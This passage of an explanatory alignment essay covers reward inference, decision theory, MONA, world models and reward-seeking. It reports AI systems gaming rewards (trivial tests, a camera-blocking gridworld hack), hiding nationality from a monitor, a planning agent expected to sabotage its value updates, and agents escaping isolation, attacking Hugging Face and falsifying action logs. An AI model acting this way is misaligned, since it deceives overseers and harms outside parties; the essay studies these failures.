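| Rocks in, diamonds out | 21 | Nearly all | About $2^{-21}$ |
| Exactly what happened, mistakes included | 60 | 1 in $2^{40}$ | $2^{-20}$ |
| Nothing | 2 | All | $2^{-2}$ |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity alone cannot rule out the explanation that the user gets everything backwards. The method rules it out by also assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want. It still counts the user's mistakes as mistakes, because building them into the utility function would make the function much longer. But the result depends on the balance between simplicity and success. If the user did better than only 1,023 in every 1,024 random policies, the first row's weight would fall to $2^{-10}$, and the method's best explanation would be that the user wanted nothing. The essay suggests finding the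 right balance by testing the method on simpler agents.

The utility function uses the model's own internal states, so nobody has to translate the operator's concepts, but the pointers problem remains. If an operator leaves out food for ghosts and the model contains no ghosts, the method may infer that the operator just likes leaving out food.

The three researchers tried the inference step only on a very small example, and they list many problems with the full design. Nobody knows how to identify all the "programs" running inside a neural network. The search for agents might pick out a chess program, a thermometer or even evolution instead of a person, because any of these could look more competent and have a simpler goal. The learned parts of the system might also develop their own goals, which Jeremy and Thomas came to consider the main problem with the approach. Thomas also doubted that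 the first human-level AI would have a separate planner to attach. James still thought separate parts might make a system easier to align, but he was less confident than before and wanted more experiments.

### Reading concepts out of trained models

Researchers have made some progress on working out when a learned representation contains the world's real variables. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that LeJEPA, a method for training the joint-embedding models that LeCun favours, recovers the hidden variables linearly in a broad class of worlds. This means that each true variable is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. The proof assumes that the hidden variables change according to a fixed rule with random noise added.

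If the board met these conditions, a designer could look for the diamond by fitting a single set of weights to labelled examples. But if the diamond and its picture were in the same place in every example, weights that tracked the picture would fit just as well. The theorem makes the representation easier to read, but the designer still needs labelled examples in which the diamond and its picture are in different places.

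Language models can also represent a hidden variable in a form that researchers can locate. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave models a few short examples of tasks that depended on an unstated number. They found that the models' internal representations were arranged according to that number along small sets of directions. This is evidence that a model can work out a hidden quantity and use it. The study didn't test whether researchers can read out a model's beliefs about the world, and the researchers already knew the number they were looking for.

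Researchers often don't know in advance which concepts a network contains. They can look for them with a sparse autoencoder, which describes the network's activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires, 2026) stresses that anyone who uses such features to steer a model or remove knowledge from it needs to know what guarantees come with them. The paper treats extraction as the problem of identifying the process that generated the data, and gives a general theorem about when this is possible.

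Testing features one at a time can also hide mistakes. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee et al., 2026) points out that researchers usually evaluate features in isolation, implicitly assuming that the underlying concepts are independent. In the vault, "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond" are almost always true together, so a feature that mixes them could score very well.

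For the same reason, high accuracy on ordinary cases is weak evidence that a reporter is honest. The direct translator and the human simulator both answer correctly in the first three rows of the vault table. A useful test needs cases like the fourth row, in which the model has the information, the people who label the data are wrong, and the experimenters know the truth. They could create such cases by hiding facts from the labellers, but a reporter that passed might still fail on tampering that the experimenters couldn't understand.

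Sometimes a learned model doesn't contain the information the reward function needs. Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun agent, for example, probably didn't represent the coin. A model trained to predict whole images is more likely to represent a coin. LeCun's joint-embedding models are meant to leave out details they can't predict, so before basing a reward on one, a designer would have to check that it keeps the details the reward depends on.

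## Does the decision procedure change what the reward asks for?

Even with a reward function that counts diamonds correctly, an agent's choice can depend on its decision procedure, as it did in the umbrella example. Two procedures can disagree even when both maximise expected utility, because they may mean different things by what to expect from an action. (Whether an agent ignores or considers later changes to its own goals is also a choice of procedure.)

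### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds 1,000 dollars and an opaque box that holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. In the version used in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), a predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The predictor was right in 99% of earlier cases.

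| Choice | The million is there | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about what the predictor did:

$$\mathbb E[U\mid \text{one box}]=0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000=990{,}000$$

$$\mathbb E[U\mid \text{both}]=0.01\times 1{,}000{,}000+1{,}000=11{,}000$$

An evidential agent therefore takes one box, and would with any predictor that was right more than 50.05% of the time. Jeffrey-Bolker values, which average over the ways an action could turn out, give the same answer.

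Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so the probability $p$ that the million is there is the same for both choices:

$$\mathbb E[U\mid do(\text{one box})]=1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

$$\mathbb E[U\mid do(\text{both})]=1{,}000{,}000\,p+1{,}000$$

The term $do$ means we imagine setting the action from outside, which cuts its link to the agent's character and therefore to the prediction. Taking both boxes is worth 1,000 dollars more whatever $p$ is, so a causal agent takes both.

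Defenders of evidential decision theory point out that its followers almost always leave as millionaires, while causal agents almost never do. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that it would be bizarre to choose an action for anything except its effects, and that everyone who took one box left 1,000 dollars behind. If both boxes are transparent, the two theories agree on taking both, because the choice is no longer evidence about the contents.

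People rarely meet a reliable predictor of their choices. MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to meet one more often, because others can copy or inspect the systems' code. For example, a user who had read a rocks-and-diamonds agent's program could predict what the agent would do on the board and use that prediction to decide how many diamonds to put there.

### The overseer's decision theory

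Many agents receive their reward from an overseer, which may be a person or a program. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) considers an overseer that scores an action by its expected utility. The overseer needs a decision theory to calculate that expectation, and the agent uses one to maximise the score. Which of the two theories determines the agent's choice depends on what the overseer can see.

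Suppose the overseer sees how much money the agent received and uses that amount as the score. An evidential agent expects a score of 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking two, so it takes one. A causal agent expects 1,000 more from taking both, so it takes both. The overseer's decision theory makes no difference, because once the overseer has seen the money, it learns nothing more about the result from the action.

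Now suppose the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An evidential overseer gives a score of 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two. A causal agent now takes one box, because doing so *causes* the higher score. A causal overseer that assigns a 50% probability to the million being there gives 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both, so even an evidential agent takes both.

| What the overseer sees | Overseer's theory | Evidential agent takes | Causal agent takes |
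|---|---|---|---|
| The money | Evidential | One box | Both |
| The money | Causal | One box | Both |
| Only the action | Evidential | One box | One box |
| Only the action | Causal | Both | Both |

The proof is short. Let $R$ be the score, $a$ the action and $o$ what the overseer observes. When the money settles the score, an evidential agent with an evidential overseer maximises

$$\mathbb E[R\mid a]=\mathbb E\big[\mathbb E[U\mid a,o]\,\big|\,a\big]=\mathbb E[U\mid a]$$

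This holds because the agent can't expect the overseer's extra information to move the estimate in any particular direction. The causal version replaces $a$ with $do(a)$. When the score depends only on the action, no hidden factor links the action to the score, so $\mathbb E[R\mid a]=\mathbb E[R\mid do(a)]$ and the agent's decision theory makes no difference.

Suppose a causal overseer sees only the agent's action. If the agent takes both boxes, the overseer agrees that it probably received only 1,000 dollars and that the best estimate of its payoff is 11,000. But if the overseer gives accurate estimates as scores, the agent will learn to take one box, which the overseer considers a mistake. To teach the agent to take both boxes, the overseer has to give that action a score of 501,000, even though it expects the action to have earned far less.

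Oesterheld concludes that if a designer wants the overseer to settle such questions, the overseer must give its score before it observes the result. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. If the overseer uses both the action and the result, the designer has to give the agent and the overseer the same decision theory. The analysis covers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, not how the agent learns.

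### What a learning agent can settle on

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn a value for each action from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest value, as Q-learning and SARSA do. In the paper's model, rewards can depend on the agent's policy as well as on the action it takes. For example, careful driving might prevent accidents for a self-driving car on a given day, but if other drivers learn that this kind of car is always careful, they may cut it off more often.

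Their version of Newcomb's problem uses smaller sums, and the predictor knows the probability $p$ that the agent takes one box. Taking one box then earns an average of $10p$, and taking both earns $10p+5$. Whatever its current policy, the agent finds that taking both earns 5 more, so it does this more and more often. But its overall average is $5+5p$, so the agent learns the worst available policy, which is to always take both boxes and earn 5 instead of the 10 it would earn by always taking one.

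Bell and colleagues explain this with a concept from decision theory. A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it might take is a best action for an agent that follows that policy:

$$\pi(a\mid s)>0\ \Rightarrow\ a\in\arg\max_{a'}q_\pi(a'\mid s)$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and $q_\pi$ is the action's true value while the agent follows $\pi$. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. The proof assumes the learner's estimates become accurate, which normally requires it to keep trying every action. Always taking one box isn't ratifiable here, because an agent with that policy would earn 15 instead of 10 by taking both boxes once.

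A ratifiable policy can also be the best one. In "Death in Damascus", a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death predicts the traveller's policy and waits in the city the traveller is more likely to choose. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability, and this is also the safest policy. But a learner that always favours the option it estimates to be best, except when it occasionally explores, never chooses evenly, so it can't settle on this policy or any other.

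The result depends on what the predictor knows. If a predictor forecasts each action with a fixed accuracy of 99%, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. A learner would then average 990,000 from taking one box and 11,000 from taking both, and would learn to take one. A learner that stops exploring could also settle on one box, because the only remaining requirement is that the actions it still takes have equal value.

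So a designer who wants another decision theory can't rely on a standard learning algorithm to adopt it just because it would earn more reward. The agent could instead learn the values of whole policies, so that it compares a value of 10 with a value of 5. Bell and colleagues say it remains to be seen how practical this is. Oesterheld's result suggests another method, in which an evidential overseer scores the action before anyone opens the boxes. The score would then depend only on the action, so even an ordinary learner would learn to take one box.

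### Letting the overseer look ahead

An agent can also get its foresight from an overseer's scores. Paul Christiano proposed this kind of agent in 2014. His *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, describes an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would make the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if other moves were better.

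Arthur isn't necessarily limited to Hugh's abilities, because he only predicts Hugh's ratings, and Hugh doesn't have to give most of them in reality. The imagined Hugh can have hours to think, powerful computers and many assistants. He can also rate very small decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next, and Christiano argues that a system built from many such decisions could be much smarter than Hugh.

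Christiano's main argument for the design is that it avoids locking in mistakes. An agent with a fixed goal may never correct a bad goal or a bad decision theory, whereas Arthur will change its own decision procedure if it expects Hugh to approve. Christiano also expects errors to do less damage. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do careless work, but it won't conceal the problem unless Hugh would approve of that too.

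The ratings still have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is actually best and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives −1,000 for a collapse, 1 for a safe crossing and 0.9 for a detour, crossing has an expected rating of about −9 and Arthur takes the detour.

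Christiano was unsure whether approval-directed agents would be as useful as goal-directed ones, and whether developers could define approval by examples. He thought the most important open question was whether anyone could build a capable agent of this kind without goal-directed behaviour developing inside it. For instance, the agent might pursue goals of its own in order to predict its overseer's ratings well.

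### Planning one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn a similar idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". For each action, MONA keeps the immediate reward, drops the later rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning would count, and adds a rating from the overseer:

$$\max_{a_t}\Big(r^I(s_t,a_t)+r^A(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

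Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that look useful to the overseer.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers wouldn't want. On the board with parameter tiles, if the goal area is empty, stepping on the diamond tile earns nothing until a diamond arrives, so an agent trained with MONA has no reason to do it unless the overseer approves. But if the diamond is already inside and the rule wrongly penalises it, stepping on the tile immediately raises the reward from −1 to +1, and MONA doesn't reduce that incentive. The overseer would have to recognise the step as bad and rate it low enough to deter the agent.

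Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three tasks. In the first two, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received the same feedback under both methods.

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When it had to write a sorting program, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code, as measured by separate tests it never saw.

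The loan task required the model to summarise an application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded answer 70% of the time, and nationality always did. The model gained 1 point for each rewarded answer and lost 1 for any other, so the best average without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is about what MONA scored. Ordinary training scored higher because the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, such as by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor meant to catch mentions of nationality gave almost no penalties.

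The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a gridworld much like rocks and diamonds. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, after which a camera sees the box and ends the episode. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in for twice the reward. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) took the first two rows of this table from data the MONA team had released and added the third from a small experiment.

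| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The exact approval came from a program that had already solved the intended task, and a designer wouldn't normally have such a program. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent sometimes had to plan several steps ahead to do the task well. Planning further ahead also made the agent more likely to block the camera.

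### What short-sighted training gives up

MONA gives up plans that work for reasons the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. They think MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. MONA can still improve on human performance. They prove that it earns at least as much reward as an expert if the approval for each action equals the reward the expert would go on to earn after it. They don't recommend the method for current systems, whose reward hacking they thought people could probably still detect and correct.

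An overseer could try to recover some of this performance by checking the results of actions, but this can cause the hacking to return. In one version of the loan task, the researchers gave each summary to a separate, fixed model and used the reward from that model's decision as approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, this time to influence the other model. Christiano had included hindsight among the resources an overseer might use, and this experiment shows how using it can go wrong. It also gives designers another reason, besides Oesterheld's, to have the overseer score an action before seeing the result.

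Heath tested a more realistic source of approval by training two simple classifiers, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other whether it would lead to hacking. Heath used the difference between their predictions as the rating. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that fails at almost everything has few chances to hack. Heath therefore leaves open whether longer training would make it more useful or lead it to start hacking.

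Farquhar and colleagues also accept that removing the incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An agent could reach the first stage of a hack by accident and then exploit it within a single step. They cite a 2020 criticism by the researcher Richard Ngo, who warned that a model trained for short-term reward might still learn to pursue longer-term goals.

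## Do trained AI systems have separate parts?

The language model that Farquhar and colleagues trained with MONA is a single neural network. Engineers train such networks end to end, adjusting all the internal numbers together until the outputs score well. Nobody writes a reward function, a world model or a planner into the network, so a designer who wanted to change one of these parts would first have to find it, if it exists. The strongest result so far concerns the world model.

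### A world model hidden in a policy

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, however its developers trained it.

The agent in the theorem is a policy that takes a history and a goal and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ smaller goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The environment must have fixed rules and a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other.

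The proof shows how to extract the model by giving the agent choices. Suppose a push on a slippery board moves a rock one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells otherwise. An investigator who doesn't know these probabilities gives the agent a goal with two alternatives. Over ten pushes, the rock must move a single cell either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times, and the agent must commit to one alternative at the start.

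| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ | Chance of more than $k$ | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32% | 68% | More than 7 |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | At most 8 |

The agent changes its choice between 7 and 8, so the investigator estimates, without looking inside the agent, that about eight pushes in ten move the rock one cell. An agent with $\delta=0.1$ can't choose wrongly in either row, because a wrong choice would put its chance of success too far below the best.

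If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the slippery push and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.19 when $n$ is 11 and at most 0.06 when $n$ is 101. Even an agent with half the best possible chance of success gives an estimate within 0.08 when $n$ is 101. Agents that can pursue long goals must therefore have learned a good model, even if they often fail. But they may know little about rare events. If a push has a 1% chance of crushing the diamond, the error bound is about 1.5 percentage points for $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, so the agent might act as if this could never happen.

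Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents with longer records learned to achieve longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the goal length, so making goals four times as long roughly halved the error.

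They also prove that nobody can recover even a rough model from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state. A language model trained with MONA may still have a world model, because it had already learned a great deal from text. The result shows only that short-sighted choices need not reveal such knowledge.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't establish that an agent has a separate world model, because a giant table listing the best action for every history and goal would also satisfy it. An investigator could extract a world model from the table, but no part of the table would predict anything, and engineers couldn't correct a prediction in the extracted model without rewriting the corresponding actions in the table. Richens and colleagues accept that their proof shows a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

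The method also doesn't reveal the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues compare it with two others. Planning starts from a model and a goal and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and a model and infers the goal. Their method starts from a policy and a goal and recovers the model, so the investigator has to know the goal already. If the agent was pursuing a different goal, as the CoinRun agent was, the investigator could infer the wrong probabilities from its choices.

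The extracted model describes the real environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. Under the different assumption that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same method recovers that model instead, including its mistakes. The proof doesn't cover environments that the agent can only partly see, such as the dim board.

### What reward does during training

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner disputed the common assumption that training an agent with reward produces an agent that wants reward. The writer Gwern replied that reward is the goal for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The online forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the disagreement.

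Turner's argument begins with how reward enters the calculation. In the simplest policy-gradient method, training changes the network's internal numbers $w$ after an action by

$$\Delta w=\alpha\,R\,\nabla_w\log\pi_w(a\mid s)$$

Here $R$ is the reward that followed action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The last factor is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. A positive reward moves the numbers in that direction, and a negative one moves them the other way. The network doesn't need to receive $R$ as an input or represent it anywhere. If the agent recognised a diamond and pushed it into the goal area, the update strengthens whatever led from recognising the diamond to pushing it. On this account, reward shapes how the agent thinks, and the agent may end up caring about diamonds.

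One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should favour agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward during it, such as diamonds in the goal area. He adds that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people have other aims. An agent that already cares about diamonds would stay off the parameter tiles if stepping on them would train it to seek the tiles, just as the realistic agent refuses to replace its utility function.

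Turner agrees that AIXI would maximise reward, since that is built into its equation, but he doubts that trained networks become more like AIXI as they improve.

Turner's original argument was weaker for language models. He had argued that an agent would have no concept of reward early in training, so training could not strengthen thoughts about it. But before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on text about reward, graders and AI systems that cheat. Turner has since accepted this and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce an agent whose main aim is reward.

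### An agent that plans with learned values

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, considers an agent whose designers make its world model, value function and planner separate parts of its program. The agent learns the world model and value function during training, perhaps in a form nobody can interpret, but engineers still know where each part is stored.

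In Byrnes's agent, reward arrives only after the agent has acted, so the planner can't use the reward function to score an imagined plan. It has to use the learned value function, so the agent in effect pursues whatever that function rates highly. Current-reward agents instead apply their actual reward function to predicted futures.

Byrnes describes the whole system as an agent with desires and a little "demon" that edits them. The demon is a simple learning rule. It compares the reward with what the agent expected and adjusts the value of whatever the agent was thinking about:

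$$V_{\text{new}}=V_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,(r-V_{\text{old}})$$

If the agent valued an outcome at 10 and received a reward of −5, a step size of 0.1 lowers the value to 8.5, ignoring later rewards. Once the agent predicts a reward correctly, the prediction error is zero and the value stops changing.

As a result, whichever concept predicts the reward first tends to keep the credit, which Byrnes calls "finders keepers". Suppose an agent estimates value by adding one number for "the diamond is in the goal area" and another for "the scorer has recorded a success". In training, the two events always occur together and earn a reward of 1. The table shows what the agent learns if the demon adjusts both numbers equally whenever the agent is aware of both.

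| What the agent understands when training begins | Value of the diamond | Value of the recorded success |
|---|---|---|
| Only the diamond | 1 | 0 |
| The diamond and the scorer | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent in the top row already predicts every reward, so it may later learn all about the scorer without coming to value a recorded success. It does not value a faked score, while the agent in the bottom row would be as satisfied with a faked score as with an unrecorded diamond. A language model that has read about graders may be closer to the bottom row.

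Byrnes mentions two other influences on how much an agent comes to value the reward signal itself. Training may give most of the credit to events just before the reward, in which case the signal comes too late to gain much value. But training may also favour simple patterns in the agent's inputs, which would lead the agent to value the signal more. He expects many agents to develop a weak drive for reward that competes with other desires, as it does in people.

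### Where learned values go wrong

Byrnes argues in *My AGI Threat Model* that a value function must differ from the reward function because the two take different inputs. A reward function might check whether someone is pressing a button, while a value function rates concepts in the agent's world model. For example, a person can dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, even though nothing in the brain's system for detecting pain or food responds to infinity.

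The same history of rewards could also produce different sets of values. A penalty for lying could teach an agent to dislike lying or to dislike getting caught. The learning rule may credit the wrong cause, as when a woman on a date thought the butterflies in her stomach meant she was in love, but she was coming down with flu. An agent may also manage its own training, which Byrnes compares to people leaving their phones across the room to be less tempted to look at them.

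Turner and Byrnes agree that trained agents don't automatically seek reward, but they give designers different advice. Turner recommends that designers use reward to strengthen the right habits instead of looking for a reward function that is safe to maximise. He thinks an agent is unlikely to seize its reward signal unless there is a specific reason training would have strengthened that aim.

Byrnes's agent is designed to plan, and he expects that by default it would sabotage the demon to protect its present goals. He suggests two ways to use the separation between its parts. Designers could find the concept of "the demon continuing to edit undisturbed" in the world model and give it a very high value, or find the concept of the reward signal and fix its value at neutral. He did not have the tools for reading the world model that both methods require. He also proposes splitting the value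 function into dozens of learned assessments, such as how likely a plan is to bring in a rock, and a short formula that combines them. People could read the formula and change it immediately.

None of this is possible in a network that has no separate value function.

### What would tell the accounts apart

In ordinary training, an agent that wants reward, an agent with useful habits and an agent that plans with learned values may all behave the same way. The table shows three tests applied to a rocks-and-diamonds agent whose reward comes from an automatic scorer.

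| Test | The agent wants reward | Reward has shaped its habits | It plans with learned values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a recorded success without a diamond | It takes the success | It usually ignores the offer | It depends on the value of a recorded success |
| Change its beliefs about what the scorer rewards | Its behaviour follows the scorer | Its behaviour changes little | It depends on how much the scorer's verdict matters to it |
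| Raise the stored value of rocks | It depends how it chooses actions | There may be no single value to change | It plans to bring in rocks |

The first two tests can show whether an agent seeks reward. Only the third gives direct evidence about whether the agent has a separate value function, and it requires access to the agent's internals.

An agent's written reasoning is not conclusive evidence of its goals. Turner points out that a language model that writes about doing something "to get higher reward" might just mean doing the task well. It might also be imitating text about AI systems, or pursuing reward as a means to something else.

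He also separates two kinds of behaviour that researchers call reward hacking. In one, an agent finds an unintended way to satisfy the scorer, such as writing code that passes only the given tests. In the other, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. Most known cases in language models are of the first kind, which a learned habit could explain.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

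In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried to lead the language model Claude, step by step, to alter its own reward function. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* reports that Claude did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This counts against the idea that reward was Claude's main aim. But a model can seek reward without altering the reward function, by working out what its grader likes and producing that.

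In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a test for that behaviour, which follows the pattern of the table's middle row. They further trained one copy of a model on documents describing what its grader rewards and another on documents describing a grader with different preferences, then compared how the two copies behaved. If the model is pursuing the intended objective, changing the preferences described should make little difference.

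Højmark and colleagues used a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a capabilities-focused training run. In one scenario, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. It broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completing the task, and 9% of the time when they described a grader that rewards honesty. The model often gave the grader's preference as its reason.

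Neither a fixed wish to finish tasks nor a fixed wish to be honest explains both figures. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during reinforcement learning. A further test used a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trained to be a reward hacker. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86%, compared with 33% for the unmodified model.

These results are hard to explain with a simple version of the habits account. A habit of finding out what the grader wants and doing it would explain them, but such a habit is very close to a goal. Byrnes's account also fits the results, if the grader's approval has gained value during training. The results don't show that reward is the model's final aim, because a model that wanted to please its developers might treat the grader's preferences as evidence of what the developers want. In a stronger test, researchers would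 tell the model plainly that the developers and the grader disagree.

The experiment suggests that beliefs and aims play separate roles in the model's choices. The researchers gave the model a new belief about the grader, and its choice changed as one would expect if it wanted the grader's approval. But they did this by retraining the model, which can change weights anywhere in the network, so the model may still store its beliefs and aims together.

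### When cheating changes the measurement

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, encountered reward hacking when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task ruled out. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up.

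| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. They come from scoring the same behaviour under different rules, and the most generous rule gives a figure more than 20 times as high as the strictest. If a training process made the same mistake as the most generous rule, it would reward the cheating and make it more common.

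The cheating alone doesn't show whether the model wanted a high score or was repeating methods that had earned reward in training. METR believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. This would be natural if certain situations trigger a habit, but an agent that wanted to pass would also pay attention to wording about what counted as a pass.

METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR would worry more if a later model appeared to behave much better, since that model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. OpenAI reported some incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

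### Agents that tried to understand their scorer

An incident in July 2026 gives a more detailed picture of what such agents believe about scoring. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records, and they published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

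Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. But they thought the scorer would also check how they got the answers and reject any obtained improperly. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

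The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so their answers would have passed. They spent days trying to get around a check that wasn't running, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at an answer in case the scorer noticed. A false belief about the scorer, combined with an aim of passing, explains those precautions, while a general habit of cheating doesn't.

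The agents' aim is less clear. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts to get information for the group, which seems odd if each wanted only its own attempt to pass. But the organisers of these experiments often recruited agents that had little to lose, either because they had little budget left or because, as the organisers argued to some of them, they had already lost any chance of a valid score. Wijk and colleagues also describe agents as generally inclined to help each other, even when they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

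The agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but did not try to alter the record of their reasoning, though a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. This fits the habits account better. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, and the investigators suggest that the agents may have learned from this to disregard scorers that read it. They also offer other explanations, such as what the agents had read about the test.

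The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, so we can't tell from it whether training gave the agents being studied the goal of getting a passing score, or whether they adopted that goal because the task set it.

### Looking for the parts inside a network

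The clearest pattern in this behaviour is that the agents' beliefs about a scorer affected what they did. Describing them as having beliefs and an aim helps to predict their actions. But a network could produce the same behaviour by consulting a stored goal, by combining many habits, or by predicting what a determined agent would do next. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here too, since several combinations of goal and decision procedure can fit the same behaviour.

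Researchers can get more evidence by examining the network's internal activity. Richens and colleagues describe a common method in which researchers train a small program, called a probe, to read information such as the state of a game board from that activity. They then change the network's internal representation of the board and check whether the network moves as if the real board had changed. Researchers have used such methods to find representations of the world in networks trained only to act or to predict text. Others have reported signs of planning in networks not designed to plan.

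A successful probe doesn't always show that the network contains a separate part. Richens and colleagues warn that the information a probe finds might be in the network, the probe or the combination of the two. Changing the representation and observing the result gives better evidence that the network uses it. However, showing that a network represents the board doesn't show that it represents a goal.

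Researchers could look for a separate goal in a rocks-and-diamonds network by finding activity that marks diamonds as the target and changing it to mark rocks. If the goal is separate, the agent should start collecting rocks as skilfully as it had collected diamonds, and its predictions about where each push would send an object should stay the same. If the agent became clumsy or its predictions got worse, the change had probably damaged something that the goal shares with the world model or the planner. In a similar experiment, researchers could raise the estimated value of one position and check whether only the agent's plans changed.

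Even a clear result would apply only to the situations the researchers tested. A network might represent its goal one way on familiar boards and another way when it discovers the parameter tiles. Engineers who changed only the first representation could then find the agent still pursuing diamonds, or its score, on a new board.
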